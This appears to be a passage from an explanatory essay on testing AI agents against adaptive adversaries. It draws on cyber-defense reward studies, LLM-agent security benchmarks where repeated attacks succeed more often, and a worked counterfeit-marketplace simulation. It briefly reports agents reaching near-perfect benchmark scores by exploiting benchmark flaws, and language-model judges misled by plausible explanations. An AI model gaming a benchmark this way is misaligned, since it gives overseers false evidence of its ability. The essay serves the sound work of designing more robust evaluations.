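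This retest was closer to a fixed-opponent test, because the opponents had learned to beat the old targets and hadn't trained against the new ones. When Wang and colleagues trained new opponents, early results suggested that the improved targets held up in most settings but needed further rounds of training in the others.

### Measuring what the reward omits

In those games, the target's score was also what its principal wanted. More often the two differ, and then even a good adaptive opponent is of little use if the testers record only the score. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) distinguished the score from what the principal wanted, using a simulated network of 16 computers.

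One program attacks the network and another defends it. The defender's reward starts at zero and falls each turn by about 0.1 for each ordinary computer the attacker controls and by 1 for each server. It also falls by 1 if the defender takes a machine out of service to restore it, and by 10 if the attacker disrupts operations. The researchers deliberately left three important servers out of this reward: the database, the login server and the public front end. A separate measure, the resilience drop, records the damage to those three.

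| Defender | Reward (closer to zero is better) | Resilience drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Only watches | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained on the reward | −588 | 0.61 |
| Trained with a bonus for protecting the three servers | −1,146 | 0.01 |
| Switches to protecting the three servers once one is hit | −1,842 | 0.08 |

Training on the reward cut the penalties by more than 80% but did not help the three servers. The researchers had designed the reward to allow this, so we can't infer from the result how often real rewards fail in the same way. It does show that the score can improve greatly without any improvement in the wider outcome.

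The bonus worked well on the small network but much less well on one with 46 computers, where the resilience drop was 0.48, compared with 0.59 for a defender trained without the bonus. The defender that switched priorities kept the drop at 0.08 on the larger network too, but its penalties there were about five times those of the defender trained on the reward alone.

The attackers in this study follow scripts. Some wander through the network, while others know the layout and go straight for the important servers. None of them picks a server because the defender has left it open, so the damage comes from the defender's neglect rather than from attackers adapting. Mujtaba and colleagues mention other work that trains attackers and defenders together. Using an attacker trained this way, while keeping their two separate measures, would test the defender against an opponent who adapts.

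### Putting a test together

Suppose an online marketplace is choosing between two AI agents that remove listings for counterfeit goods. It scores them on the share of these listings they remove, and the careful agent scores 50% while the aggressive one scores 80%. A simulation could show what happens when the counterfeiters respond.

The marketplace first needs an outcome measure that nobody uses to reward the agent. This could be the total that buyers lose to counterfeiters, including in sales away from the site. In a live trial, the marketplace could survey a random sample of buyers. The survey would be as independent of the agent's records as the mystery shoppers in Chile were of the inspectors' records. A separate team should hold the results, because the measure becomes another local score if the developers tune the agent to it. Direct counts are safer than a language model's judgment.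 *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that plausible explanations can mislead language models acting as judges, and recommends fixed checks for hard rules.

The simulated counterfeiters need a goal of their own, a budget and more than one sales channel. Say they want profit and have 100 hours a week between them. A fake listing takes an hour and, if it stays up, brings in £50 from a buyer. They can also approach buyers privately. A private sale takes two hours and costs the buyer £100, of which the counterfeiters keep £40 after paying for contact details. The counterfeiters who know how to sell privately have 60 of the 100 hours.

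An hour spent on private sales therefore earns £20. An hour spent on listings earns £25 against the careful agent, so nobody switches, but only £10 against the aggressive agent, so everyone who can switch does. The simulation should also let adversaries give up, although none of these would, since listings still earn them something.

Bystanders can respond too. Honest sellers report many of the fakes, but the aggressive agent also removes some honest listings by mistake. Suppose some of the sellers it annoys stop reporting, and its removal rate then falls from 80% to 75%. In a simulated war, the bystanders might instead join the enemy. Testers rarely know how strongly bystanders will react, and the evidence from Vietnam, Iraq and Chechnya is mixed, so testers should try a range of values, including no reaction.

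The test then has to run for several rounds, because counterfeiters can't learn that listings no longer pay until the agent has removed some. In a security benchmark for language-model agents, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026, *Adaptive Adversaries*) found that attackers succeeded in at most 1% of contests on the first attempt but in 8–17% within 15 attempts, depending on the defending model.

Some of that rise could come from luck, since anyone who tries 15 times has more chances to succeed. Jain, Hartmann and Li therefore ran three of the scenarios with two kinds of attacker, both limited to 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none. In another comparison, attackers won 57% of contests against a defender with no memory of earlier rounds and 31% against one that remembered them. The marketplace should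 therefore test each agent with the memory and retraining it will have in use.

Finally, the marketplace needs a frozen-adversary control, a second run of the simulation in which the counterfeiters and honest sellers keep behaving as they did at the start. The agent, number of rounds and random events stay the same, so the difference between the two runs is the effect of the counterfeiters and sellers adapting to the agent. Without the control, the marketplace could blame the agent for a rise in private sales that would have happened anyway.

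Each agent then has four numbers: its score and the wider outcome, before and after the response.

| Agent | Fake listings removed, before | Fake listings removed, after | Buyers' weekly loss, before | Buyers' weekly loss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 50% | £2,500 | £2,500 |
| Aggressive | 80% | 75% | £1,000 | £3,500 |

After its opponents respond, the aggressive agent faces only 40 fake listings. Ten stay up and cost buyers £500, while 30 private sales cost them £3,000. The aggressive agent looks better on the number of fake listings, the number that stay up and the losses from those listings. It looks worse only on losses from private sales, which is the figure that matters to buyers.

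Another run can show which response caused the harm. If the counterfeiters respond but the honest sellers keep reporting, buyers lose £3,400, so the loss of reports accounts for only £100. The marketplace should also run the simulation without any agent. With all 100 listings up, buyers would lose £5,000, so they still lose less with the aggressive agent than with none.

The adversary's goal can change which agent does better. Suppose the testers had told the simulated counterfeiters to do as much damage as possible instead of making money. Counterfeiters who could sell privately would then do so against either agent, because an hour of private selling costs buyers £50. Buyers would lose £4,000 with the careful agent and £3,500 with the aggressive one, so the marketplace would choose the aggressive agent, which is the wrong one for the counterfeiters it actually has. A worst-case adversary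 is the right choice in a zero-sum game, or when the principal has no idea what its opponents want.

### Limits of adaptive tests

An agent may do well in a test only because the simulated adversary was weak. In the benchmark of Jain, Hartmann and Li, attackers were still making progress when they reached the limit of 15 attempts. Three attacking models together found about twice as many distinct successful inputs as the best single one, at three times the cost. Some attacking models also refuse to try strategies that a human attacker might use. *AgentDyn* (2026), another security benchmark, acknowledges that its attacks are relatively weak against the newest models.

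An attacker that works well against one defence may fail against another, so testers have to search for new attackers for each agent. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) evaluates each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier studies used far fewer, such as 30, 50 or 216. Reusing old attacks takes less work but misses many weaknesses. When Jain, Hartmann and Li replayed successful attacks, 67% of replays against the original model worked, compared with only 12% against other models. If the marketplace tested a new agent only with tricks that had beaten the old one, it would probably overestimate how safe the new agent was.

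Simulated adversaries also can't use a channel that the designers didn't think of. If the marketplace had left private sales out of its adaptive test, the test would have estimated buyers' losses at £1,250 with the aggressive agent and £2,500 with the careful one, and the marketplace would again have chosen the wrong agent. Fraud investigators and former counterfeiters could suggest missing channels. The marketplace could also introduce the agent in a few randomly chosen regions first and look for losses that the simulation didn't predict.

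Testing two agents under three assumptions about bystanders, with ten repetitions and a frozen control for each, takes 120 runs, half of them against an adversary that has to learn. Developers may want to screen agents with fixed tests, which take less compute, but in this example the fixed test would have eliminated the careful agent, so they would need to keep some cautious, lower-scoring agents for the adaptive test.

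A published test can itself become a target. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) points to agents that achieved near-perfect scores by exploiting flaws in a benchmark without doing the intended tasks, and recommends treating the benchmark as a system that someone will attack. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* calls for hiding test cases and replacing them regularly. Training a new adversary for every test helps because developers then have no fixed list of attacks to prepare for. But they could still learn which channels the simulation contains and guard only those, so testers should keep some channels secret and change them from time to time.

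Real adversaries can also learn from a test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) considers an attacker who watches a system pass its certification and then changes tactics. Because the change comes after the test, the marketplace would have to keep measuring buyers' losses for as long as it uses the agent.
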